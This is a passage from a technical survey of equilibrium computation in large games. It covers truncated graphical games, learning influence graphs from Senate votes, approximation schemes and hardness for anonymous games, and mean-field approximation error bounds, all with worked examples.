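As with other approximate equilibria, the strategies may be far from any true equilibrium even when the truncation bound is tiny. Suppose two players each get δ if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The game has three equilibria: both play 0, both play 1, or both toss fair coins.

If the modeller drops the link between the two players and averages over the missing player's actions, each player expects δ/2 whatever she does. It is then an equilibrium of the reduced game for one player to choose 0 and the other to choose 1. In the true game, either player could gain only δ by switching alone. But at least one player's probability must change by 1/2 or more to reach any true equilibrium, even if δ is one millionth.

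With more players, weak links can also greatly change the number of equilibria. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Honorio and Ortiz, 2012) compares a game without influence to one in which every player has the same tiny positive influence on every other. All 2^n outcomes are pure equilibria in the first game, but the second has only two pure equilibria, in which all players choose the same action. For 100 players, leaving out these influences raises the number of pure equilibria from two to about 1.3·10^30.

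Strategies close enough to a true equilibrium always form an approximate equilibrium, as *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains, but an approximate equilibrium may not be close to a true one.

In some games with continuous actions, truncation does keep strategies close to the true equilibrium. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2026) studies players who each respond to the average action of their neighbours. Its main assumption is that when this average changes, a player's best reply changes by at most ρ times as much, where ρ < 1. To approximate one player's equilibrium action, the paper solves the game only for players within k links of her and counts everyone farther away as 0 in the averages. The result differs from her true equilibrium action by at most 2ρ^k·M, where M is the largest size an action can have. With M = 1, this bound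 guarantees an error below 0.01 from k = 8 if ρ is 0.5, and from k = 51 if ρ is 0.9.

*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021) gives a related condition. If the total influence on each player is weaker than the effect of her own action, the game has a single equilibrium, and players reach it by repeatedly switching to their best replies.

Neuman and Tuschmann's theorem doesn't cover mixed strategies in two-action games. It requires payoffs that curve downwards in a player's own action, so that her best reply shifts gradually. In a two-action game, a player's expected payoff is linear in her probability of choosing action 1. Her best reply jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as action 1 becomes slightly better than the other action, so a tiny influence can reverse her choice.

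### Learning the graph from payoffs

The modeller needs to know which influences are weak. Finding δ_ij exactly can require comparing 2^(n−1) pairs of entries in player i's table. Sampling these pairs can show how much player j usually matters, but it may miss a rare large effect, such as the effect of a deciding vote.

Duong, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Learning Graphical Game Models*, start from a list of action combinations and each player's payoffs. They choose a limited number of neighbours for each player. They estimate each entry in a player's table by averaging her observed payoffs over all combinations in which she and these neighbours took the given actions. If the data include every combination, this is the same as assuming that the dropped players toss fair coins to choose their actions. The best set of neighbours gives the smallest mean squared difference between estimated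 and observed payoffs.

Without a limit on the number of neighbours, the algorithm could link everyone, because adding a neighbour never increases this difference. Duong and colleagues compared several ways of choosing neighbours within the limit. A greedy algorithm adds whichever neighbour reduces the difference most and never removes one. Branch-and-bound finds the best set of neighbours by ruling out groups of sets that can't beat one it has already found.

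The tests used two-action games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, including 25 games on 13-player trees and 25 on 10-player graphs with half of all possible links. When the data contained every payoff without noise, the greedy algorithm was nearly as accurate as branch-and-bound and much faster. With only 50 of the 1,024 action combinations in the data, branch-and-bound was substantially more accurate and took about as long as the greedy algorithm.

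Small samples also limit how many neighbours the modeller can usefully keep. With five neighbours, a player's table has 64 entries, so 50 observations leave at least 14 of them empty. Duong and colleagues filled such gaps with the average of all observed payoffs.

Random payoffs make the greedy algorithm's task easier, because each true neighbour usually has a visible effect by herself. Suppose instead that a player gets 1 when two neighbours match and 0 when they differ. The player's average payoff is 1/2 whichever action either neighbour takes, so adding only one of them doesn't improve the estimates, and the greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either. Random payoffs also make most links strong, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well these methods distinguish weak influences from none.

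### Learning the graph from behaviour

Often only the players' actions are public. Honorio and Ortiz study this case with linear influence games, in which each player chooses −1 or +1. Player i prefers +1 when

Σ_j w_ij·x_j > b_i,

where x_j is player j's action, w_ij is j's influence on i, and b_i is i's threshold. The task is to find the weights and thresholds from a record of joint actions.

Finding a game in which every observed outcome is an equilibrium isn't enough, because if all the weights and thresholds are zero, every player is indifferent between her two actions and every possible outcome is an equilibrium. Honorio and Ortiz therefore assume that each observation is a random pure equilibrium with probability q and a random non-equilibrium outcome otherwise. The best-fitting game then has many of the observed outcomes among its equilibria but few equilibria overall.

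Counting the equilibria takes too long in large games, so Honorio and Ortiz also use faster methods. One is logistic regression, which predicts each player's action from everyone else's. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero, and the remaining weights become the edges of the graph.

They applied these methods to 613 US Senate votes from 1995, 380 from 2001 and 215 from 2008, counting abstentions as votes against. To compare models, they used samples of 20 senators, few enough that they could still count the equilibria. Their games predicted held-out votes better than Ising models, which are standard statistical models of linked yes-or-no variables.

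They also learned graphs for all 100 senators. A game of this size has 100 unknown numbers per senator, and they estimated these from as few as 215 votes. Influence was stronger within parties than between them, and influence between parties declined from 1989 to 2010. Most of the learned games had between 100,000 and a million pure equilibria, out of 2^100 possible outcomes.

These graphs don't show who really influenced whom, as Honorio and Ortiz themselves stress. They give three different three-player games in which the only pure equilibria are everyone at −1 and everyone at +1:

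- Player 2 copies player 1, and player 3 copies player 2.
- Players 2 and 3 both copy player 1.
- Each player follows the other two.

If the data consist of pure equilibria, no amount of data can distinguish these games. But the games lead to different predictions if somebody intervenes. Suppose all three players are at +1 and an outsider pays player 2 to switch to −1. Player 3 follows in the first game but stays at +1 in the second.

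Honorio and Ortiz accept this limit because they want to know which outcomes are stable, for example to identify the most influential senators, and this depends only on the set of equilibria. The later *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) has the same aim, and derives how many observations are necessary and sufficient to recover the set of pure equilibria of a sparse linear influence game, rather than its graph.

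We also can't infer the size of payoffs from observed actions. If we multiply a player's weights and threshold by ten, her best replies stay the same, but every influence on her payoff becomes ten times as large. A modeller who has only voting records therefore can't calculate δ_ij or bound the error from leaving out a link. Doing so requires data on payoffs, or an experiment that measures how much players will give up to keep their preferred action.

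## Games in which only the number of players choosing each action matters

In the minority game with 101 players, everyone affects everyone else equally, so a modeller can't leave out any links without causing a large error. But a player's payoff depends only on her own action and how many of the other 100 players choose the same one, so she needs one payoff for each of her two actions at each number from 0 to 100.

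Theorists call a game anonymous if each player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how many of the others choose action 1. The players can still have different tastes. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, give the example of researchers deciding whether to attend a conference. One might prefer a meeting of 200 people to a workshop of 20, while another might prefer the workshop. If all the players have the same payoff table, as in the minority game, the game is also symmetric.

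With n players, the number of others choosing action 1 ranges from 0 to n − 1. A player's table therefore has 2n entries, and the whole game has 2n², or 2n if it is symmetric.

| Players | General game | Anonymous game | Symmetric game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 32 billion | 1,800 | 60 |
| 100 | about 1.3·10^32 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | about 10^304 | 2 million | 2,000 |

The short table is exact if a player's payoff never changes when two of the others swap actions. The market game does not meet this condition. Ana earns 1.0 at North if Ben is at North and Cleo is at South, but only 0.2 if Ben and Cleo swap. One other trader is at South in both cases, so a table based on the count would have one entry for two different payoffs.

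### Pure equilibria

A symmetric game with two actions always has a pure equilibrium. Let D(m) be a player's gain from choosing action 1 instead of action 0 when m others choose action 1. If m players in total choose action 1, the outcome is an equilibrium when

D(m − 1) ≥ 0 and D(m) ≤ 0.

Under the first condition, none of the m players choosing action 1 gains by switching to action 0. Under the second, none of the other players gains by switching to action 1. If D(0) ≤ 0, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose action 0, and if D(n − 1) ≥ 0, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose action 1. Otherwise D is positive at 0 and negative at n − 1, so there is some m between 1 and n − 1 with D(m − 1) > 0 and D(m) ≤ 0, and it is an equilibrium for m players to choose action 1.

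*Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Goldberg and Turchetta, 2014) finds this point by binary search. Each step checks the middle of the range and keeps a half in which D is positive or zero at the start and negative at the end. With a million players, this takes about 20 steps. In the minority game, D(49) is 0.02 and D(50) is 0, so 50 players choosing action 1 and 51 choosing action 0 is an equilibrium.

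When players have different tables, there may be no pure equilibrium. Every two-player game is anonymous, because there is only one other player to count, and this includes matching pennies. With three players, the probabilities in the only equilibrium can be irrational. Goldberg and Turchetta give an example in which the players' gains from choosing action 1 are as follows:

| Others choosing action 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
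|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1/2 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the players choose action 1 with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.53 and 0.21. The first is exactly (√241 − 7)/12.

### Computing expected payoffs

When players randomize, computing a player's expected payoff directly means summing over all 2^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions, even if the payoff table is short. In an anonymous game, we can instead sum over the n possible values of the number of others who choose action 1, if we know the probability of each value. This number follows a Poisson binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads when we toss several coins with different biases.

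We can build this distribution by adding one opponent at a time. After we add opponent j, who chooses action 1 with probability p_j, the count can be i in two ways. Either it was already i and she chose action 0, or it was i − 1 and she chose action 1:

P_j(i) = (1 − p_j)·P_(j−1)(i) + p_j·P_(j−1)(i − 1).

Suppose a researcher's three colleagues will attend a workshop with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Before we add any of them, the count of attendees is certain to be 0.

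| Colleagues added | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | | |
| First (0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Second (0.2) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | |
| Third (0.5) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The 0.49 in the last row, for example, is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.72. If attending gives the researcher 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1 when zero, one, two or three colleagues come, her expected payoff from attending is

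0.36 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.598.

She should therefore attend if staying at home gives her 0.5.

The calculation is exact and takes about n²/2 updates, because each new opponent adds one column. With 30 players, that is 464 updates for each player, compared with 537 million terms in the original sum. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method for finding correlated equilibria needs only these expected payoffs, so it runs in polynomial time for anonymous games too.

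### Why similar counts give similar payoffs

Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder because infinitely many sets of probabilities are possible. The approximation algorithms rely on players reacting only to the distribution of the number of players choosing each action, so two sets of strategies that produce nearly the same distribution also produce nearly the same expected payoffs.

We measure how close two distributions are by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose the researcher's three colleagues each attend with probability 0.8/3, so that the expected number attending is still 0.8. The probabilities that 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them attend become about 0.394, 0.430, 0.156 and 0.019. The distance from the original distribution is 0.06. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no expected payoff can change by more than 0.06.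 The researcher's expected payoff from attending falls by 0.036, to 0.562.

If the strategies in an exact equilibrium change so that the distribution each player faces moves by at most δ, the payoff from each of her actions changes by at most δ. An action that was best before is then at most 2δ worse than the other. If no player starts using an action she wasn't using before, the new strategies form a well-supported 2δ-Nash equilibrium. An algorithm can therefore search a limited list of distributions, provided that every possible distribution is close to one on the list.

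### Rounding without changing the count

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou build such a list by rounding every probability to a multiple of 1/k. Rounding to the nearest multiple doesn't work. If 100 players each choose action 1 with probability 0.01 and k = 10, every probability rounds to 0. At least one player chooses action 1 about 63% of the time before rounding, but none ever does after it.

A better method is to round some players' probabilities up and others down so that the expected count stays about the same. In this example, ten players can use 0.1 while the other 90 use 0. The chance of a count of 0 is then 35%, compared with 37% originally, and the distance between the two distributions is about 0.03. In their 2007 paper, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that there is always a way to round that moves the distribution by at most a constant times 1/√k, regardless of the number of players.

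The algorithm then considers only how many players use each multiple of 1/k as their probability, not which players use it. With 30 players and k = 10, there are about 848 million possibilities, compared with 1.7·10^31 if each player's probability is chosen separately.

For each possible list of probabilities, the algorithm must decide which player uses which one. The assignment doesn't affect the distribution of the total count, so the algorithm can work out what a player would face if she took a particular probability from the list. For each player, it marks the probabilities that would be nearly best for her, then tries to assign every player one of her marked probabilities. This is a bipartite matching problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

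The running time is n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, so the algorithm is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2008) extended the scheme to any fixed number of actions. But the exponent makes it impractical even with two actions. If the hidden constant is 1, an error of 0.1 needs k = 100, and there are then about 2.6·10^29 ways to divide 30 players among the 101 probabilities.

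### Few players randomize, or all use the same probability

Daskalakis (2008), in *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, removed 1/ε from the exponent of n by showing that some approximate equilibria have a simple form. For any whole number k, there is an equilibrium with an error of order 1/k in which one of the following is true:

- At most k³ players randomize, and their probabilities are multiples of 1/k².
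- Everyone who randomizes uses the same probability, which is a multiple of 1/(kn).

The second form is possible because the sum of many independent choices has nearly a normal distribution, which depends only on its mean and variance. Suppose 50 players choose action 1 with probability 0.3 and another 50 with probability 0.7. The expected number choosing action 1 is 50, and the variance is 21. The mean and variance are the same if 84 players choose each action with probability 0.5, eight always choose action 1 and eight always choose action 0. The two distributions of the count are less than 0.001 apart.

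Each player responds to the number of other players who choose action 1, so we also have to check the counts that leave out one player. If the eight who always choose action 1 come from the group that used 0.7, and the eight who always choose action 0 come from the other group, the expected value of each of these counts changes by at most 0.3. Their distributions then change by at most about 0.03. If the original strategies were an exact equilibrium, no player can gain more than about 0.06 by deviating from the new ones.

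The algorithm searches for an equilibrium of the second form by trying every combination of the number of randomizing players, the probability they share and the number of players who always choose action 1. It solves a matching problem for each of these roughly k·n³ combinations.

The first form takes much longer to search. With k = 10, up to 1,000 players may randomize, and 1,000 players can divide among the multiples of 1/100 in about 10^144 ways. The total running time is a polynomial in n times (1/ε)^O(1/ε²). This is a large theoretical improvement but still impractical for small ε.

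### Matching more than the mean and variance

A faster method for the few-randomizers case appears in Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2018), in *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium*, the extended version of a paper from 2009. It describes a set of probabilities by the sums

Σp_i, Σp_i², Σp_i³, …

The first sum gives the mean of the count, and the first two together give its variance. If two sets of probabilities agree on the first d sums, the distance between their count distributions shrinks exponentially as d grows, whatever the number of players. In the example with 100 players, the first three sums are 50, 29 and 18.5 for both sets of strategies, so it isn't surprising that their count distributions are so close. The fourth sums differ, at 12.41 and 13.25.

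For an error of ε, the algorithm needs only about log(1/ε) of these sums. It guesses their values and uses them to estimate the distribution each player faces, and so which probabilities she would accept. It then adds the players one at a time, recording the running totals they can reach, to check whether some acceptable choice of probabilities produces the guessed sums. The running time is poly(n) · (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)).

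The earlier schemes fix their list of candidates in advance and use the payoffs only to test them. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that in a slightly more general setting, where payoffs depend on separate counts for three types of player, the number of candidates in such a list must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε.

### Adding noise to smooth the payoffs

All these schemes become slow if ε must shrink as the number of players grows. Goldberg and Turchetta found a faster method for moderately small ε. In their method, every player randomizes slightly, so no single player can change anyone else's expected payoff by much.

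Suppose a player gets 1 if at least 5,000 of the 10,000 others choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. A single other player can then change this payoff from 0 to 1. Now suppose each player picks an action but carries out the opposite one with probability ζ = 0.1. The number of others who carry out action 1 then has a standard deviation of 30, and if one of them changes her pick, the player's expected payoff changes by only about 0.01.

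This smoother game always has an approximate equilibrium in which no player randomizes. For a given x, the algorithm estimates how many players would prefer action 1 if x others chose it. If no one would at x = 0, the algorithm assigns everyone action 0, and if everyone would at x = n − 1, it assigns everyone action 1. Otherwise, the number who prefer action 1 is above x at x = 0 and at or below x at x = n − 1, so binary search can find where it crosses x. Players with a clear preference at that point get the action they prefer, and the algorithm assigns the nearly indifferent players so that the number choosing action 1 matches x.

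Increasing the noise ζ makes payoffs smoother, but it also makes players use the wrong action more often. Smoothing leaves an error of order 1/(ζ√n) with n players, and the wrong actions add an error of up to ζ. The two errors balance when ζ is about n^(−1/4), so the total error is also of order n^(−1/4). For 10,000 players, n^(−1/4) is 0.1.

The algorithm estimates the smoothed payoffs by sampling. Apart from logarithmic factors, it looks up about n^(3/2) of the 2n² payoffs and takes about n^(3/2) steps. It succeeds with probability at least 3/4. By contrast, Goldberg and Turchetta proved that finding an exact equilibrium can require a number of look-ups proportional to n².

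*Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart, 2016) combines noise with the sums of powers. It first shows that every anonymous game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses both actions with probability at least ε. The variance of the count is then at least nε(1 − ε). If ε = n^(−1+α) for a fixed α > 0, this bound is roughly n^α, which grows with n.

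When the variance is this large, two distributions are close if a fixed number of their sums agree, so the list of candidates has polynomial size. The algorithm finds an equilibrium with error n^(−1+α) in polynomial time, but the exponent of the running time grows as α shrinks. With a million players, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03, while n^(−0.8) is about 0.000016. Unlike Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's first schemes, the algorithm also reaches errors this small with any fixed number of actions.

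Cheng and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm with an error of about n^(−1/3), in which each player uses one main action but picks at random with a small probability.

| Method | Error | Running time with two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, rounding | ε | n^O(1/ε²) |
| Daskalakis | ε | polynomial in n, times (1/ε)^O(1/ε²) |
| Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, sums of powers | ε | polynomial in n, times (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)) |
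| Goldberg and Turchetta | about n^(−1/4) | about n^(3/2) |
| Cheng and colleagues, simple strategies | about n^(−1/3) | about n³ |
| Cheng and colleagues, general method | n^(−1+α) | polynomial in n for fixed α |

An error of 1/n seems to be a barrier for polynomial-time algorithms. Cheng and colleagues showed that if such an algorithm can reach an error of n^(−c) for some constant c above 1, then anonymous games have an FPTAS, whose running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

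### How counts can reveal individual probabilities

Anonymity might seem to hide the players' individual strategies completely. In October 2026, Zhengyang Liu showed in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* that it hides much less than that, with an example involving two opponents. If both choose action 1 with probability 1/2, the expected count is 1. It is also 1 if one of them always chooses action 1 and the other never does. But the count distributions differ:

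| Opponents' probabilities | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A player who receives 1 if both of her opponents choose action 1, and 0 otherwise, has an expected payoff equal to the product of their probabilities of choosing action 1. This is 1/4 if both probabilities are 1/2, and 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. Her expected payoff therefore depends on the individual probabilities and not only on their average, which is 1/2 in both cases.

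If we know the sum and product of two opponents' probabilities, we can work out the two probabilities but not which opponent has which. An anonymous payoff can't depend on who has which probability, because swapping the opponents leaves the count distribution unchanged. Hardness proofs need players who respond to particular opponents, so they use probabilities of very different sizes to identify the opponents.

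The method is easiest to see with odds, p/(1 − p). The probability of a count of r is proportional to the sum, over all groups of r opponents, of the product of their odds. Suppose three opponents have odds of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. A count of 1 has relative probability 0.10101, almost all from the first opponent acting alone. A count of 2 has relative probability 0.00010101, almost all from the first two acting together. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.001, the second opponent's odds. Doubling those odds nearly doubles the ratio, while doubling either of the other opponents' odds changes it by at most about 1%.

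A player who gains 1 from action 1 when the count is 2, loses 0.001 when it is 1 and is indifferent otherwise will respond almost entirely to the second opponent. But if the second opponent doubles her odds, the player's expected gain from action 1 is only about 0.0001. The incentives shrink extremely fast with more opponents on smaller scales, and players in an approximate equilibrium can ignore any incentive smaller than the permitted error.

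This is why the hardness results need very high accuracy. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou (2014) proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* that finding an equilibrium with exponentially small error is PPAD-complete for games with seven actions, and Cheng and colleagues noticed that five were enough. Liu proved that, for every fixed rational c > 0, finding an equilibrium with error 2^(−n^c) is PPAD-complete even in two-action anonymous games.

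Two actions make the proof harder because each player has only one free probability, which can't both serve as a label and hold a separate value. Liu therefore stores each value in a pair of players, as the first player's share of their combined odds. Probabilities of higher counts include the odds of earlier pairs, so a stored value would distort later ones. Extra players adjust their odds to cancel this effect. In equilibrium, the pairs' values solve a system of quadratic equations that encodes Pure-Circuit, the circuit problem used to prove the exact thresholds for graphical games.

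The payoffs in these games can be very simple. In some, action 0 always gives a payoff of 1/2, and for all but two players, the payoff from action 1 is constant except at five or fewer values of the number of players choosing action 1.

### What happens at an error of 1/n

An error of 2^(−n^c) is much smaller than most applications would need, so the result says little about practical accuracy. For games with three actions, Liu also proved a lower bound at an error of 1/n. Any deterministic algorithm takes time

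n^(log^(1−o(1)) n)

if ETH-for-PPAD, the unproved conjecture that End-of-Line takes roughly exponential time, is true. This grows faster than any polynomial, so under the conjecture three-action anonymous games have no FPTAS. Algorithms with a running time of about this form already exist, so the bound can't be much higher.

The third action helps because each player then has two free probabilities instead of one. Liu can place the labels for m players on a square grid with about √m rows and columns. A payoff that depends on one player can then be built by isolating her row and column, which requires a polynomial of degree about √m in the counts. With two actions, all the labels lie on a line, and isolating one requires a polynomial of degree about m.

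The degree determines how many players the game needs. On the grid, it needs about 2^(√m·log m) players. If the conjecture holds, solving the original problem takes time roughly 2^m, which is more than any polynomial in the number of players. On a line, the game would need about 2^(m·log m) players, which is more than 2^m, so the same argument gives no useful bound.

| Error | Two actions | Three actions |
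|---|---|---|
| n^(−1+α), for fixed α > 0 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 1/n | Quasi-polynomial time, possibly polynomial | More than polynomial time under ETH-for-PPAD |
| 2^(−n^c), for fixed c > 0 | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

For two actions, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach an error of 1/n, or whether there is an FPTAS. A proof of PPAD-completeness at 1/n is unlikely, because the existing algorithms would then solve every PPAD problem in quasi-polynomial time.

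Goldberg and Turchetta narrowed down the FPTAS question. They showed that it is enough to study games in which a player's payoff depends only on the total number of players choosing action 1, including herself. To convert an ordinary two-action anonymous game into this form, let D(x) be a player's gain from action 1 when x others choose it. Her new payoff is f(0) = 1/2 when the total is 0, and it then follows the rule

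f(x + 1) = f(x) + D(x)/(2n).

If x other players choose action 1, a player who joins them raises the total from x to x + 1 and gains D(x)/(2n). Her incentives have the same signs as in the old game but are 2n times smaller. The two games therefore have the same exact equilibria, and an ε-Nash equilibrium of the old game is an ε/(2n)-Nash equilibrium of the new one.

Games of the new form have an approximate equilibrium in which every player chooses an action by tossing a fair coin. A player's own choice shifts the total by only one, which barely changes its distribution when many others are tossing coins. With 101 players, the expected payoffs of a player's two actions differ by at most 0.08. But converting back to the original game multiplies the error by 2n, which is 202 here, so the guarantee becomes worthless. An FPTAS would avoid this problem because it could reduce the error in the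 new game by a factor of 2n and still run in polynomial time.

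## Replacing the other players by their average in a one-shot game

In an anonymous game, we can compute a player's expected payoff exactly from the distribution of how many others choose action 1. With a million players, building this distribution takes about 5·10^11 updates for each set of strategies. Mean-field approximation replaces the distribution with a single number, the expected share of the others who choose action 1.

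### The procedure

Let N = n − 1 be the number of other players, and write u(a, x) for a player's payoff from action a when a share x of the others choose action 1. We treat u as a continuous function of x, although only the shares 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 can occur.

1. Suppose that the share is x for certain.
2. Find each player's best reply to x.
3. Look for an x at which these best replies produce a share of x.

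If all the players have the same payoffs, the solutions depend only on the gap D(x) = u(1, x) − u(0, x). If D(x) = 0, every player choosing action 1 with probability x is a solution. Everyone choosing action 0 is also a solution if D(0) ≤ 0, as is everyone choosing action 1 if D(1) ≥ 0. If neither condition holds, binary search finds a solution to within one millionth in 20 steps, regardless of the number of players.

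The solution is unique if action 1 steadily loses its advantage as more players choose it, as a road does when it gets congested. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) gives a similar condition for games with any number of actions. If players want to do what others do, there may be several solutions.

If the players have different payoffs, we calculate the share who prefer action 1 at each x and look for the point where this share equals x. Players who are indifferent at that point can make up any gap between the share and x.

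The mean-field calculation ignores random variation in the number of players who choose action 1. If 100 players each choose by tossing a fair coin, this number has a standard deviation of 5, but the calculation treats it as exactly 50. In some versions, x is the share of all n players who choose action 1, and the calculation then also ignores the effect of a player's own choice on x.

Ignoring the spread causes no error if payoffs are linear in x, because the expected value of a linear function depends only on the mean. In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) give an example in which people decide whether to go out during a pandemic. Staying at home gives a payoff of h, and going out gives 1 − x, where x is the share of the others who are out. The mean-field solution is to go out with probability 1 − h, which is also the only exact symmetric equilibrium for any number of players.

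### Two bounds on the error

Suppose the N other players choose action 1 independently with probabilities p_1, …, p_N, which may differ. Let X be the share who actually choose it and x̄ its expected value. The variance of X is

Σ p_j(1 − p_j)/N² ≤ 1/(4N),

because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4.

If u has Lipschitz constant L, changing the share by some amount changes the payoff by at most L times that amount. The average distance between X and x̄ is at most the standard deviation of X, so

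|E[u(a, X)] − u(a, x̄)| ≤ L·E|X − x̄| ≤ L/(2√N).

A better bound holds if the payoff curve is smooth. Suppose its second derivative is never larger than M in either direction. By Taylor's theorem, u(a, X) equals u(a, x̄), plus a term proportional to X − x̄, plus a remainder of at most M(X − x̄)²/2. The middle term averages to zero, because X is above and below x̄ by equal amounts on average. This leaves

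|E[u(a, X)] − u(a, x̄)| ≤ (M/2)·1/(4N) = M/(8N).

With L = 1 and M = 2, the bounds are 0.05 and 0.0025 for N = 100, and 0.005 and 0.000025 for N = 10,000. Having 100 times as many players reduces the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

The mean-field error can come close to the first bound when the payoff has a kink. Suppose an action pays |x − 1/2| and each of the 100 other players chooses an action by tossing a fair coin. The mean-field payoff is 0, but the true expected payoff is about 0.04, so the error is about 80% of the bound. A kink matters much less if the expected share is several standard deviations away from it.

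As with dropped links, a player at a mean-field solution can gain at most twice the bound on the error in each payoff by deviating. The solution is therefore a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game, with ε = L/√N, or M/(4N) if the payoffs are smooth.

Yardim and colleagues prove a version for any number of actions, with x replaced by the shares of all n players choosing each action. If everyone uses the mean-field strategy, no player can gain more than

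4L/√n + (4 + 2√2)L/n.

The second term includes the player's own effect on the shares. With L = 1 and 100 players, the bound is about 0.47, so the theorem is more useful for its rate than for its constants.

Many mean-field results bound only the average gain from deviating, taken over players' private characteristics, so a few players with unusual characteristics might gain a lot. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, bound the gain for every player under a strong Lipschitz condition. Under a weaker condition, their bound covers only players whose characteristics lie within some distance of the centre, but this distance grows with n. The two bounds derived above apply to each player, as long as L or M is large enough for everyone's payoffs.

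### An entry game

Suppose several firms decide at the same time whether to enter a new market. Entering pays (1 − x)², where x is the share of the other firms that enter, and staying out pays 1/4. In the mean-field solution, the two payoffs are equal, so (1 − x)² = 1/4 and each firm enters with probability 0.5.

With five firms, each firm has four possible rivals. If each rival tosses a fair coin, the number that enter has the following distribution:

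| Rivals entering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Payoff from entering | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The expected payoff from entering is 0.3125, not 0.25. The payoff curve is steeper when few rivals enter, so a firm gains more from an unusually empty market than it loses from an unusually crowded one. Entering is therefore better than staying out, and 0.5 isn't an exact equilibrium.

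For any entry probability p, the expected payoff from entering is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to 1/4 gives the exact symmetric equilibrium.

| | 5 firms | 101 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field entry probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact entry probability | 0.566 | 0.5025 |
| True payoff from entering if rivals use 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.2525 |
| Payoff from staying out | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gain from always entering instead of using 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.00125 |

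The gain in the last row is half the difference between the two payoffs, because a firm that tosses a coin already enters half the time. The mean-field solution is a 0.03125-Nash equilibrium with five firms and a 0.00125-Nash equilibrium with 101. It is also an approximate well-supported equilibrium, with errors of 0.0625 and 0.0025 respectively.

The error in the payoff from entering is exactly M/(8N) in both cases, because the second derivative is 2 everywhere and a fair coin has the largest possible variance. The first bound is much looser here. The payoff curve has a slope of −2 when nobody enters, so L is 2 and the bound is 0.5 with five firms and 0.1 with 101.

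### A firm's own entry

If x is instead the share of all firms that enter, including the firm itself, the mean-field solution is still 0.5, but an entering firm makes the market more crowded for itself. With five firms, its expected payoff from entering when the others use 0.5 falls from 0.3125 to 0.2. Staying out is then better, and the exact entry probability falls from about 0.566 to about 0.426. With 101 firms, it falls only from about 0.5025 to about 0.4975.

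Here the firm's own effect lowers the payoff from entering by about twice as much as the spread of the count raises it. For smooth payoffs both effects are of order 1/N, so a model that includes one should usually include the other. If x excludes the player herself, as in the rest of this section, no correction for her own effect is needed.

### Players with different strategies

Opponents with the same average probability can produce different count distributions, as the previous section showed. If two of a firm's four rivals always enter and the other two never do, the expected share is still 0.5, but the count is always two, so the firm's payoff from entering is exactly 0.25.

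*Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (Tembine, 2018) studies the error from replacing unequal strategies with their mean, for any number of players. If the payoff doesn't depend on which player does what, the first-order effects cancel because the players' differences from the mean add up to zero. The remaining error depends on the payoff's second derivative and the variance of the strategies across players. In the entry game, replacing unequal probabilities with their mean raises the expected payoff from entering by this variance divided by N. For the four rivals the variance is 0.25, so the expected payoff rises by 0.0625, from 0.25 to 0.3125.

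The mean-field share can therefore be accurate even when the mean-field strategies are not. With 101 firms, it is an exact pure equilibrium for 50 particular firms to enter and the rest to stay out. The entrants earn more than 1/4, and a firm outside would earn exactly 1/4 by joining them. But the firms need a way to settle which of them enter, such as a licence or who was there first.

### How far away the exact equilibrium can be

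In the entry game, a payoff error of 0.0025 moves the equilibrium probability by 0.0025, because D(x) has a slope of −1 at the mean-field solution. In general, the distance to the exact equilibrium is roughly the payoff error divided by the absolute slope of D, so it may be large if D is nearly flat.

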